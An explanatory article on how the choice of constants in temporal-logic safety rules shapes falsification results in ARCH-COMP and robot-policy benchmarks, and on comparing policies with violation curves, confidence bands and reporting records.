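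ARCH-COMP is a competition for programs that test and verify control systems. In its falsification category, the teams receive the same models and temporal-logic rules and look for inputs that violate them. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give the results of eight tools. In one of the models, a neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet. The input is a reference position between 1 and 3, and the magnet should move there and settle:

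$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,37]}\big(|Pos - Ref| > \alpha + \beta|Ref| \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,|Pos - Ref| < \alpha + \beta|Ref|\big).$$

Whenever the magnet is further from the reference than the tolerance $\alpha + \beta|Ref|$, it must return to within the tolerance in at most two seconds and stay there for one second. $\alpha$ is 0.005. The competition's list of formulas sets $\beta$ to 0.03, but the results also cover a version with 0.04.

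Raising $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.04 widens the tolerance by about 30%, from 0.035 to 0.045 when the reference is 1 and from 0.095 to 0.125 when it is 3. The higher value makes the rule easier to satisfy in both places where $\beta$ appears, so every input that violates the rule at 0.04 also violates it at 0.03.

The table shows the results for the constrained input format, in which the reference takes three constant values over 40 seconds. Each tool ran ten times per version, with up to 1,500 simulations per run.

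| Tool | How it searches | Runs with a violation, $\beta = 0.03$ | Mean simulations | Runs with a violation, $\beta = 0.04$ | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATheNA | robustness plus hand-written hints | 10 | 53 | 1 | 305 |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 10 | 76 | 0 | – |
| ForeSee | tree search over the parts of the formula | 10 | 127 | 5 | 809 |
| ARIsTEO | a fast approximation of the model | 10 | 129 | 4 | 358 |
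| GLLMPro | a language model, GPT-5, proposes inputs | 10 | 158 | 10 | 170 |
| Random sampling | no guidance | 10 | 277 | no result | – |

With the constant set to 0.03, no tool's success rate is distinguishable from that of random sampling, but the simulation counts differ. By that measure, ATheNA looks best and GLLMPro worst of the five tools. At 0.04 the order almost reverses. GLLMPro still finds a violation every time, while the two tools that were fastest at 0.03 have one success in 20 runs between them.

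The average simulation counts at 0.04 are also misleadingly low for tools that often fail, because they cover only successful runs. ATheNA's average of 305 comes from a single successful run. If every failed run used its full 1,500 simulations, the averages over all runs would be about 1,380 for ATheNA, 1,150 for ForeSee and 1,040 for ARIsTEO, compared with 170 for GLLMPro.

The competition's validation program did not confirm the results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA on this controller, so the most reliable evidence comes from the other three tools. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it splits one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the rules for a model. ForeSee's drop from ten successes to five is smaller, but chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time, and its successful runs also took six times as many simulations.

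### Why a looser limit makes tools look worse

At any given limit, some share $p$ of the allowed inputs leads to a violation. Loosening the limit can remove inputs from this set but never add any. A random search that tries $N$ inputs finds a violation with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N,$$

and without a budget it would need $1/p$ simulations on average.

Random sampling took an average of 277 simulations at $\beta = 0.03$, which suggests that about 0.36% of the inputs violate the rule. Because this average comes from only ten runs, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The table shows what would happen if the share were smaller.

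| Share of inputs that violate | Average simulations needed | Chance of success within 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | 277 | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 78% |
| 0.036% | 2,770 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 14% |

If changing the constant to 0.04 shrank the share of inputs that violate the specification tenfold, random sampling would succeed in about four of ten runs instead of all ten, even though the program stayed the same. Success rates and simulation counts therefore depend on the constant as well as the tool.

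Guided searches depend less directly on the size of the violating set. For a rule with a single limit, such as "the speed is always at most $v$", raising $v$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the robustness of every rollout. The rollouts keep the same order, so an optimiser that only compares scores tries the same inputs as before but needs to run for longer. The magnet rule's tolerance grows with the reference, so raising the constant from 0.03 to 0.04 adds 0.01 to the tolerance at a reference of 1 and 0.03 at a reference of 3. This can change which inputs look most promising.

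ATheNA's developers write a hint for each rule after studying the model. For the magnet, the hint is to keep the reference low at 20 seconds, and Khandait and colleagues list no separate hint for the version of the rule with 0.04. A hint that works well at one constant may work badly at another, which may be part of ATheNA's problem.

A tool can also find a tiny violating set quickly if it has information about where to look. One rule for a simulated car with automatic transmission requires its speed to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. When the inputs were constrained, random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA failed in every run, but GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation every time. Its prompts contain the original signal names, including "throttle" and "brake", and full throttle is an obvious input to try. No input to the magnet controller is as obvious, so GLLMPro's perfect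 score there is more impressive, unless the public benchmark was in GPT-5's training data.

Time bounds have the same effect as limits on signals. Another transmission rule requires the car to stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling takes an average of 74 simulations to violate this rule. When Jin and colleagues mined the shortest stay in second gear on a similar model, random sampling took 1,015 simulations to get it down to 0.102 seconds. If the competition required a stay of only a tenth of a second, the same tools would probably do much worse.

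The allowed inputs also affect the result, even when the constant stays the same. Two rules for a fuel controller both require the error in the air–fuel ratio to stay below 0.007 from second 11 to second 50. With the throttle below 61.2 degrees, random sampling finds a violation in all ten runs, after an average of 25 simulations. It never finds one when the throttle is between 61.2 and 81.2 degrees. Another tool, FlexiFal, finds one in that range in every run, so violations do exist there.

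### Estimates of the violating share

Part-X, an algorithm from the same toolbox as ConBO-LS, directly estimates the falsification volume, which is the share of the input space that violates the rule. It divides the space into smaller and smaller regions, models the robustness within each, and gives a 95% confidence range for the volume. The table compares these estimates with the results of random sampling on constrained inputs.

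| Rule | Part-X's range | Random runs with a violation | Mean simulations | Share implied by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in third gear for 2.5 s | 84–100% | 10 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 12–28% | 10 | 19 | 5% |
| Car below 35 for 4 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 6–19% | 10 | 157 | 0.6% |
| Magnet, $\beta = 0.03$ | 0–14% | 10 | 277 | 0.4% |
| Car below 120 for 20 s | 0–0.06% | 0 | – | – |
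| Steam condenser pressure between 87 and 87.5 | 0–0.003% | 0 | – | – |

As expected, random sampling takes longer as the volume of violating inputs shrinks, and it fails completely for the last two rules. This supports the idea that success rates largely reflect how much of the input space violates a rule.

The volume estimates are much less convincing. If at least 6% of the inputs violated the third rule, random sampling should need 17 simulations or fewer on average, but it needed 157. For the second-gear rule, Part-X estimates a range with both ends at zero, even though it found a violation in all ten of its runs. Khandait and colleagues avoid analysing these estimates in depth, which seems wise. When random sampling succeeds, its simulation count is probably a better guide to the volume.

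Neither method has a result for the magnet at 0.04, so nobody has measured how much the set of violating inputs shrank. The formula guarantees that the set didn't grow, and the tools' failures suggest that it became much smaller. An evaluator could measure the change with little compute by simulating 20,000 random inputs once and scoring the stored traces with both constants. About 70 of the inputs should violate the rule at 0.03, and the evaluator would count how many of those still do at 0.04.

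### What the competition fixes and what still varies

The magnet comparison is possible because the competition controls much of what usually differs between papers. It fixes the models, the formulas with their constants, the range of each input, the limit of 1,500 simulations and the number of runs. Teams must also submit the inputs they found, and a separate program checks whether these stay within the allowed range and violate the rule.

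It is worth validating the violations that falsification tools report. FalCAuN, which samples signals only at intervals, reported some violations that the validation program did not confirm. The program also wrongly rejected ARIsTEO's throttle inputs for the fuel controller. These inputs were below the limit of 61.2 degrees, but so close to it that the results file rounded them to exactly 61.2, which the program treated as invalid.

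The competition has two input formats. In the constrained format, the rules prescribe the shape of the signal, such as the three constant references for the magnet, while in the other, teams choose how to build their signals within the allowed ranges. The input format can affect the results as much as the constant does. At $\beta = 0.03$, random sampling needs an average of 39 simulations with the freer inputs and 277 with the constrained ones. At $\beta = 0.04$, ForeSee succeeds in nine of ten runs with the freer inputs and five of ten with the constrained ones.

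Several other things still vary:

- The teams use their own computers and different versions of MATLAB.
- CRLFal, which learns to find violations by reinforcement learning, stops after 100 simulations.
- ARIsTEO gets up to 1,500 extra simulations on its fast approximation of the model.
- GLLMPro's budget doesn't count proposals that it discards before simulation.
- Some teams tune their tools for each rule, and many tools have no results for some of the rules.

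Khandait and colleagues therefore decline to name a winner. The magnet comparison avoids most of these problems because each tool is compared with itself, and the main thing that changes is $\beta$.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists the same formulas, with the same constants, as the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition added five artificial models but didn't change the existing formulas. The organisers reused ConBO-LS's 2025 results for 2026 because the benchmark had stayed the same.

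Constants differ between the competition and other research. Hoxha and colleagues' transmission example limits engine speed to 4,500 revolutions per minute over a 30-second drive, while the competition's engine rule allows 4,750 and covers only the first 10 seconds. Two papers that report success rates on "the automatic transmission" may therefore have tested different rules.

### Two knife policies that swap places

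The choice of constant can change which of two robot policies looks safer, as well as how easy a single system looks to falsify. Suppose policy A always produces the six-sample knife run, and policy B passes the person at the same distances but moves the knife at a constant 0.35 m/s.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed of A (m/s) | Speed of B (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
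| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

One evaluator sets $c = 0.45$ m and $v = 0.25$ m/s. The person then counts as near only at second 3, when A moves at 0.22 m/s and B at 0.35 m/s. A passes with a robustness of +0.03, and B fails with −0.10.

Another evaluator sets $c = 1.10$ m and $v = 0.40$ m/s, so the person counts as near at every sample except the first. B never exceeds the limit and passes with +0.05. A fails with −0.10 because it moves at 0.45 m/s at second 1 and 0.55 m/s at second 5. Both evaluators applied the same rule correctly to the same runs, but a falsifier would return a counterexample only for B with the first evaluator's constants and only for A with the second's.

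The two staircases show where this happens. B's staircase is flat because every distance threshold above 0.35 m requires a speed limit of at least 0.35 m/s. A's starts below this line and crosses it at $c = 0.60$ m.

| $c$ (m) | Speed limits that only A satisfies (m/s) | Speed limits that only B satisfies (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.35 | none | none |
| above 0.35, up to 0.50 | 0.22 to just under 0.35 | none |
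| above 0.50, up to 0.60 | 0.30 to just under 0.35 | none |
| above 0.60, up to 0.80 | none | 0.35 to just under 0.40 |
| above 0.80, up to 1.00 | none | 0.35 to just under 0.45 |
| above 1.00, up to 1.20 | none | 0.35 to just under 0.55 |
| above 1.20 | none | 0.35 to just under 0.60 |

The original constants, $c = 0.70$ m and $v = 0.35$ m/s, favour policy B. Lowering $c$ to 0.60 m and $v$ to 0.30 m/s favours policy A instead. Outside these ranges, the two policies get the same verdict.

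There is some reason to prefer A, which slows down when the person is close. Both policies fail the rule with the calculated clearance, assuming the same illustrative arm, but at the worst moment A is only 2 cm too close for its speed, while B is 16 cm too close. Someone more worried about a person a metre away suddenly stepping towards a fast-moving knife might still prefer B.

If a specification has only one speed limit and each policy is run once, changing the limit cannot reverse the ranking of two policies, because the one with the lower top speed passes whenever the other does. A ranking by violation rate over many rollouts can reverse, even with only one limit. A policy that often goes slightly over a strict limit has a higher violation rate than one that occasionally goes far over it, but a lower rate once the limit is loose enough.

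### Violation rates in SafeManip and ManiGuard

One might look for the same effect in two published robot benchmarks, SafeManip and ManiGuard. Both test π0 and π0.5, two related VLA policies, and report how many rollouts break at least one rule. The ManiGuard figures are for policies fine-tuned on its demonstrations and tested without the benchmark's deliberate changes to the scene or instruction.

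| | SafeManip, RoboCasa365 | SafeManip, LIBERO | ManiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 in kitchens | 40 on tabletops | 200 in six household families |
| Versions of each π model | one for all tasks | one for all tasks | one per task family |
| Rollouts per policy | 2,500 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Rollouts with a violation | 29–42% across five policies | 3–27% across seven policies | π0 23.8%, π0.5 17.5% |

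Both policies have clearly higher violation rates on SafeManip's kitchen tasks than in ManiGuard. Some of SafeManip's constants are stricter. For example, it counts a container as upright only within 15 degrees of vertical, while ManiGuard allows most objects in its clutter tasks to tilt by up to 45 degrees. But the two differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the constants.

Violation rates in SafeManip depend heavily on the tasks. Huang and colleagues used the same rules and nearly all the same constants for both of its suites, but found far fewer violations on LIBERO than on RoboCasa365. Within RoboCasa365, the violation rate rises from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest, which give a robot more chances to go wrong.

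The mix of tasks has a large effect in ManiGuard too. Its clutter family makes up more than a quarter of the 600 rollouts and has no violations. Excluding it would raise π0's violation rate from 23.8% to 32.9%, which is within SafeManip's kitchen range, and π0.5's from 17.5% to 24.1%. This would close much of the gap without changing any constant.

The benchmarks also test for different violations. A robot that leans on a cupboard for two seconds can violate SafeManip's contact rule without doing anything that ManiGuard checks for. Adding a rule can raise but not lower the share of rollouts with at least one violation, whatever constants the other rules use.

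Changing the denominator can reverse a conclusion. Peng and colleagues report violation rates both for all rollouts and for "engaged" rollouts, in which the robot touches an object relevant to the task. Fine-tuning raised π0's overall rate from 16.7% to 23.8%, so it seems to have made the policy less safe. But the rate among engaged rollouts fell. The overall rate was lower before fine-tuning because the robot often touched nothing and so could not violate a rule. For π0.5, the overall rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%, while the rate among engaged rollouts fell from 54% to 21%. SafeManip's main rates use a third denominator, the number of situations that could have produced a violation.

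Even SafeManip's violation rates for the same set of kitchen tasks have changed a lot. An earlier version of the paper reported violations in 69.7% of π0's rollouts and 82.8% of π0.5's, about twice the current rates. For the most successful version of another policy, GR00T N1.5, the rate fell from 71.8% to 35.5%. The current monitor has tolerances and exceptions that suppress false alarms, which may explain much of the drop. Something else must also have changed, because that version's success rate rose from 43.9% to 54.7%, and a monitor that only records violations doesn't affect success.

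In that earlier version, π0.5 had a higher violation rate than π0, while in ManiGuard the fine-tuned π0.5 has the lower rate. This reversal resembles the one between the two knife policies, but it may reflect differences in how safely the policies behave, because the benchmarks use separately trained versions of both models. To isolate the effect of the constants, an evaluator would have to score one set of recorded rollouts twice with the same rules, changing only the numbers. If the recordings include each object's tilt, a good first test would be to replace ManiGuard's 45-degree threshold with 15 degrees and count how many more rollouts fail.

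## Comparing policies over a range of thresholds

An evaluator who has recorded how far each object tilted can score the same rollouts at any threshold from 15 to 45 degrees. A violation curve plots the share of rollouts that violate the rule at each threshold. Comparing two policies' curves shows which policy violates the rule less often at each threshold, so evaluators don't have to choose a constant first.

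### Violation curves

For a rule with one open threshold, the curve needs only one number from each rollout. Fix $c$ at 0.50 m in the knife rule, and let $M_r$ be the knife's highest speed in rollout $r$ while a person is nearer than that. The rollout violates every speed limit below $M_r$ and satisfies all the others. With $n$ rollouts, the curve is

$$R(v) \;=\; \frac{\text{number of rollouts with } M_r > v}{n}.$$

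A rollout in which nobody comes within 0.50 m gets a peak of zero and passes at every limit, so the evaluator should report how many such rollouts there were. If the threshold is a minimum, such as a clearance, the evaluator records the lowest value in each rollout. For a tolerance on forbidden contact, the evaluator records the length of the longest such contact. When a formula nests several time windows, binary search can find the threshold at which each rollout's verdict changes. At eight evaluations per rollout, 200 rollouts take 1,600 evaluations and no new simulation.

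Suppose an evaluator runs two policies 200 times each from random starting conditions. The steady policy usually moves the knife at a moderate speed. The erratic policy is usually slower but sometimes much faster.

| Speed limit (m/s) | Steady: violations | Steady: rate | Erratic: violations | Erratic: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 164 | 82% | 110 | 55% |
| 0.20 | 138 | 69% | 76 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 50% | 48 | 24% |
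| 0.30 | 50 | 25% | 34 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 18 | 9% | 30 | 15% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2% | 24 | 12% |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0% | 16 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 8 | 4% |

In a benchmark with a limit of 0.25 m/s, the steady policy would violate the rule about twice as often as the erratic policy, but with a limit of 0.40 m/s, the erratic policy would violate it six times as often as the steady one.

Curves like these are much older than robot safety benchmarks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value, because reinforcement learning papers often compare algorithms by a single mean or median. They credit the idea, called a performance profile, to Dolan and Moré, who used it to compare optimisation software. A violation curve is the same plot with peak speed in place of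 the score, except that a lower curve is better.

### A confidence band for the whole curve

Another 200 rollouts would give a slightly different curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, published in 1956 and sharpened by Massart in 1990, limits the error at every threshold at once. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use it to analyse simulations of probabilistic models, and their tool can export both the curve and its band. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true curve is nowhere further from the measured one than

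$$\Delta \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 200 rollouts and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\Delta$ is 0.096. The steady policy's true violation rate at 0.30 m/s is therefore between about 15% and 35%, and similar statements hold at all other limits simultaneously. Halving the width takes four times as many rollouts:

| Rollouts | Band at 95% confidence, either side |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 |
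| 200 | 0.096 |
| 600 | 0.055 |
| 2,500 | 0.027 |

The inequality works for any distribution of peaks, but the rollouts must be independent and come from the same conditions. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, apply a closely related bound to robot policies. They note that evaluators break these assumptions when, for example, they keep running rollouts until enough turn out well, or test while the light changes at sunset. They recommend recording the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first test.

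They also checked the bound on five simulated manipulation tasks. For each task they estimated the true distribution of rewards from 1,000 rollouts, then calculated 100 bounds from 40 rollouts each. The bounds should have held 95% of the time and did hold between 91% and 97% of the time. The uncorrected curves were too optimistic about half the time.

Their bound is one-sided, covering only the possibility that the policy is worse than it looked, and it is as tight as possible. With 10 rollouts, its margin is 0.369, compared with 0.387 for the one-sided DKW bound. With 200, the two margins differ by less than 0.001, so DKW's simpler formula is good enough.

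A bigger problem is that the band is equally wide everywhere, while safety depends mostly on the part of the curve near zero. The steady policy never exceeded 0.45 m/s in 200 rollouts, yet according to the band its true violation rate at that limit could be as high as 9.6%. If the evaluator had picked only that limit in advance, the standard upper bound for a single proportion would be 1.5%. With five limits picked in advance and 99% confidence for each, the bound at 0.45 m/s would be 2.3%, and all five bounds would hold together with 95% confidence. They also cover the limits in between, because the true rate can only fall as the limit rises. It makes sense to publish the band for the whole curve and these tighter bounds for a few limits chosen beforehand.

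Evaluators using real robots may want to stop as soon as the result is clear, but a band for a fixed number of rollouts does not allow this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a test that does, and that needs up to 70% fewer rollouts than standard fixed-size methods. The test separated policies faster with detailed scores for task progress than with only success or failure. Using peak speeds instead of pass-or-fail verdicts might speed up comparisons in a similar way, but the experiments did not test this.

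### Dominance and crossing curves

One policy dominates another if it violates the rule no more often at every threshold and less often at one or more. Choosing a different threshold then can't reverse the ranking. Rescaling the thresholds can't either, as long as their order is preserved, so the same policy dominates whether a drop rule limits the height of the fall or the speed at impact. Vincent and colleagues use this ordering for robot policies and make no claim about which policy is better when each violates the rule less often at some thresholds.

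Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance is rare in reinforcement learning benchmarks with many tasks, and that the curves often cross several times. In one of their comparisons on Atari games, the algorithm IQN did better than Rainbow at score thresholds of at least twice the human level and worse at lower thresholds.

To compare two measured curves, the evaluator needs both bands to hold at once. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) ensures this by dividing the permitted error probability among all the algorithms and tasks. For the two knife policies, each band has a $\delta$ of 0.025, which widens it from 0.096 to 0.105 on each side of its curve. The bands don't overlap where the curves are more than 21 percentage points apart. The curves are that far apart at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 m/s, so the steady policy almost certainly doesn't dominate.

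At high limits the curves are too close for the bands to separate them, but a paired comparison is more sensitive. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares 14 policies on the same test cases, so a difference between two policies can't come from one of them getting easier cases. If the two knife policies also ran from the same 200 starting conditions, then at 0.45 m/s there were 16 starts from which only the erratic policy violated the rule and none from which only the steady policy did. If either policy were equally likely to be the one that failed, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 33,000 experiments. That makes it very unlikely that the erratic policy dominates, so the curves do cross.

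An evaluator who tests several limits this way has to correct for the number of tests, as *LIBERO-MAX* does with Holm's method. With two limits chosen in advance, both results are significant if the smaller p-value is below 2.5% and the larger is below 5%.

When curves cross, the evaluator should report the approximate crossing point and which policy does better on each side. The knife policies' curves cross between 0.30 and 0.35 m/s. The evaluator should then watch the rollouts that produced the worse tail. If all 16 of the erratic policy's fastest passes began with the knife in the same corner of the counter, the developer may be able to fix them, which would change the comparison.

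One policy can still be judged better than another when their curves overlap near the ends of the range. All curves reach zero at a high enough limit, so no finite number of rollouts can show that one policy is strictly better everywhere. Any claim of dominance should therefore be limited to a stated range of limits.

### Two thresholds at once

If $c$ is also left open, each rollout contributes its whole staircase instead of a single peak. The share of staircases that lie above a point $(c, v)$ is the share of rollouts that violate that pair. Plotting this share over all pairs gives a violation-rate surface. The rate rises with $c$ and falls with $v$, and each contour line joins pairs with the same rate.

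Three runs are enough to show how this works. The first is the six-sample knife run. The second has a steady speed of 0.33 m/s and a closest approach of 0.45 m. The third has a steady speed of 0.35 m/s and the same distances as the first.

| $c$ (m) | All three violate limits below (m/s) | At least two violate limits below | At least one violates limits below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | 0.22 | 0.35 |
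| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Each column on the right traces one contour. The middle contour takes its value from the first run at 0.40 m, the second at 0.55 m and the third at 0.70 m. No single run has that sequence of values, so the contour does not show how a typical rollout behaves.

Researchers who compare optimisation programs have a well-developed version of this plot, the empirical attainment function, which Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall introduced in 2001. It shows the share of runs that reach a given solution quality within a given number of steps. In *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) recommend it partly because the usual method requires a somewhat arbitrary choice of quality targets beforehand.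 Choosing the constants in a robot safety rule is similarly arbitrary.

They also subtract one program's surface from another's and colour the regions where each is ahead. On one test problem, the program BFGS was ahead from 50 to about 3,200 steps, and CMA-ES was ahead after that. A similar map for two robot policies would show which pairs of constants favour each.

Confidence bands are harder for a surface, because each sample is now a staircase. López-Ibáñez and colleagues note that resampling the runs can give approximate bands. Another option is to apply DKW at several fixed distances and split the error probability among them. With 200 rollouts, the band widens only from 0.096 for one distance to 0.115 for five and 0.129 for 20. A distance between two of these doesn't need its own band, because its violation rate is at least the rate at the shorter distance and at most the rate at the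 longer one.

Three open thresholds are hard to show in one plot. A few two-dimensional slices, each with the third threshold fixed at a stated value, are easier to read.

### Summaries in one number

Tables and leaderboards usually have room for one number per policy, and the area under the violation curve is an obvious candidate. As Agarwal and colleagues note for their version of the curve, the area under the whole of it equals the average value, which here is the average peak speed. But an average can hide a few very fast passes, and evaluators usually calculate the area over a limited range. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives an average violation rate. The table joins the rates for the two knife policies with straight lines:

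| Range of limits (m/s) | Axis | Steady | Erratic | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 to 0.50 | ordinary | 28.0% | 20.5% | erratic |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | ordinary | 5.9% | 11.4% | steady |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | ordinary | 12.2% | 13.2% | steady |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | logarithmic | 14.9% | 14.2% | erratic |

The range alone can determine which policy ranks higher. The last two rows have the same range and differ only in the axis. A logarithmic axis gives more weight to low limits, where the steady policy does badly. Converting metres per second to millimetres per second would not change the ranking, because it multiplies every area by the same factor.

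With two thresholds, the summary is the area of the validity domain, averaged over rollouts. Changing the range of a threshold can also change this summary's ranking. If $c$ runs from 0 to 1.5 m and $v$ from 0 to 1 m/s, the six-sample run satisfies the specification over 65% of the rectangle, and the run at a constant 0.35 m/s satisfies it over 73%. If $c$ stops at 0.60 m, the six-sample run scores higher, with 89% against 85%.

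The spacing of the thresholds also matters. López-Ibáñez and colleagues ranked 211 optimisation programs by area, once with 51 fixed targets and once with a continuous range. On the ten-dimensional problems, the two rankings differed by 65 places in total, counting each exchange of places once.

A summary of the worst rollouts, such as the average peak among the fastest tenth, is closer to what a safety evaluator cares about. Budde and colleagues show that the DKW band also gives confidence intervals for tail averages, without further loss of confidence. These intervals can be wide. In one of their test models, the interval for the average of the lowest 30% of results was 4.56 to 10.14 after 100 simulations and 7.28 to 9.21 after 1,000. The evaluator also has to choose what fraction of results to average, so this summary still depends on an arbitrary constant.

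Any of these numbers can help sort a long list of policies, as long as the range and scale are stated and the curve is available next to the number.

### Why search results need a separate curve

A falsifier searches for bad rollouts, so the share of violations among its rollouts does not estimate the policy's violation rate. If 60 of 400 rollouts in a search exceed 0.40 m/s, the 15% mostly reflects how quickly the optimiser found a dangerous region and how long it stayed there. Adding these rollouts to the random ones would raise the curve by an amount that depends on the search program, and would invalidate the DKW band.

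Khandait and colleagues define the "falsification rate" in ARCH-COMP as the number of search trials, out of ten, that find a violation. The rate is easy to misread as the share of inputs that violate a rule, but all ten trials can succeed on a rule that well under 1% of random inputs violate.

Searches are still useful because they usually find worse cases than random rollouts do. Suppose a separate search of 400 rollouts finds one in which the steady policy carries the knife at 0.52 m/s within half a metre of a person. The policy can therefore violate limits of 0.45 and 0.50 m/s, even though its random rollouts never did. The evaluator can mark 0.52 m/s on the horizontal axis of the violation curve and label it as a search result.

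The worst case a search finds depends on the threshold it targets. Falsification tools typically stop at the first violation, so a search with a limit of 0.35 m/s may stop at a rollout that reaches 0.36 m/s without showing whether the policy can reach 0.50 m/s. To compare two policies' worst cases, the evaluator should let the search continue past the first violation, target the same few pairs of thresholds for both policies, and give both the same number of rollouts. If neither search finds a violation for a pair, either policy might still violate it.

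### What to record during a rollout

An evaluator cannot compare policies over a range of thresholds if the benchmark saves only verdicts. For the knife rule, robustness values are not enough either, so the evaluator needs the signals themselves.

The signals take up little space. A 26-second rollout at 20 readings per second has 520 samples, so storing distance, speed and whether the robot holds the knife takes about 6 kilobytes per rollout, or a little over a megabyte for 200 rollouts. Rules written later may need other signals, so it is better to save the whole simulator state, as Huang and colleagues do.

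The sampling rate affects the curve. Dropping every second reading can remove a peak but can't create one, so the curve from the thinned recording is never higher than the curve from the full recording. Comparing a policy recorded at 10 readings per second with one recorded at 20 would slightly favour the first. The ARCH-COMP organisers avoid this by listing a sample step of 0.01 seconds for each of their main models.

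The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one case. If a person walks past three times in a rollout, the evaluator could record three peaks instead of one. SafeManip similarly resets its monitor after the robot recovers from a violation, so one rollout can contribute several violations. Huang and colleagues found that violations per rollout and violations per opportunity ranked the policies in the same order on both of their suites. But a confidence band should not treat 200 rollouts with three passes each as 600 independent samples, because passes in the same rollout share a starting position and often a cause.

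### Choosing a limit and making a decision

Publishing the whole curve makes it easy to pick a flattering limit. The erratic policy's developer could truthfully advertise half as many violations as its rival at 0.25 m/s, and the steady policy's developer could advertise none at 0.45 m/s. The DKW band remains valid even if they choose the limit after seeing the results, because it covers all limits at once. Developers therefore can't exploit chance by choosing the limit, but they can still mention only the limits at which their policies do well.

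The best protection against choosing thresholds that favor one policy is to name a few reference values before the tests and report the results at all of them. Published standards can supply some, such as the 250 mm/s maximum for "reduced speed" in ISO 10218. That standard excludes homes and its limit is too high for knives, but a value that somebody else chose for another purpose is at least hard to tune to a particular policy.

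Regulators and deployers can still make a yes-or-no decision from a curve by choosing a limit, the highest violation rate they will accept at that limit, and how confident they want to be. Vincent and colleagues work through a similar decision for a robot that pours ice from a cup into a sink, with a required success rate of 60%. In one altered setting, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts, so its true success rate was at least 64% with 95% confidence, and it met the requirement. In another, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%, well below the required 60%.

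Suppose the deployer of the knife policies decided beforehand to accept a violation rate of at most 10% at 0.45 m/s. The steady policy passes because its upper bound is 1.5%. The erratic policy's measured rate is 8%, but its upper bound is about 12%, so the tests haven't shown that it meets the requirement. The deployer can then test it further or reject it. Someone with a different speed limit or a smaller tolerance for violations can use the same data to judge both policies.

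A 10% violation rate would be far too high for a robot that handles knives every day, and showing that the rate is lower requires many more rollouts. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random rollouts with no violations. At 14 seconds each, those rollouts would take almost five days on one computer, and the result would apply only to the starting conditions that the evaluator drew from.

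### A reporting record

Some existing practices already cover parts of what a report needs, such as SafeManip's account of its constants and the inputs that ARCH-COMP teams submit for checking. Agarwal and colleagues ask authors to release the results of all their runs, which lets readers calculate statistics that the authors didn't think of. A record for the knife experiment could combine these:

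| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Template | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,26]}((\text{held} \wedge d < c) \rightarrow s \le v)$ |
| Fixed constants | $c$ = 0.50 m; time bound 26 s |
| Open threshold | $v$, plotted from 0.15 to 0.50 m/s on an ordinary axis |
| Signals and units | $d$: blade to nearest part of the person, in metres; $s$: speed of the blade tip, in m/s; no smoothing |
| Sampling rate | 20 readings per second; no interpolation |
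| Provenance | 0.25 m/s from ISO 10218, outside its intended scope; 0.45 m/s and 0.50 m chosen by the evaluator |
| Reference values, declared before testing | 0.25 and 0.45 m/s; at most 10% violations at 0.45 m/s |
| Random rollouts | 200 per policy, number fixed in advance; same starting conditions for both, drawn evenly from listed ranges |
| Rollouts that did not test the rule | steady 22, erratic 25; counted as passes |
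| Violation curve | full curve for each policy, with a 95% band of 0.096 either side |
| Rates at the reference values | steady 50% and 0%; erratic 24% and 8% |
| Search results, kept separate | 400 rollouts per policy, aimed at $c$ = 0.50 m; fastest pass 0.52 m/s (steady) and 0.71 m/s (erratic) |
| Files | raw signals, starting conditions, random seeds, versions of the policies and simulator, scoring code |
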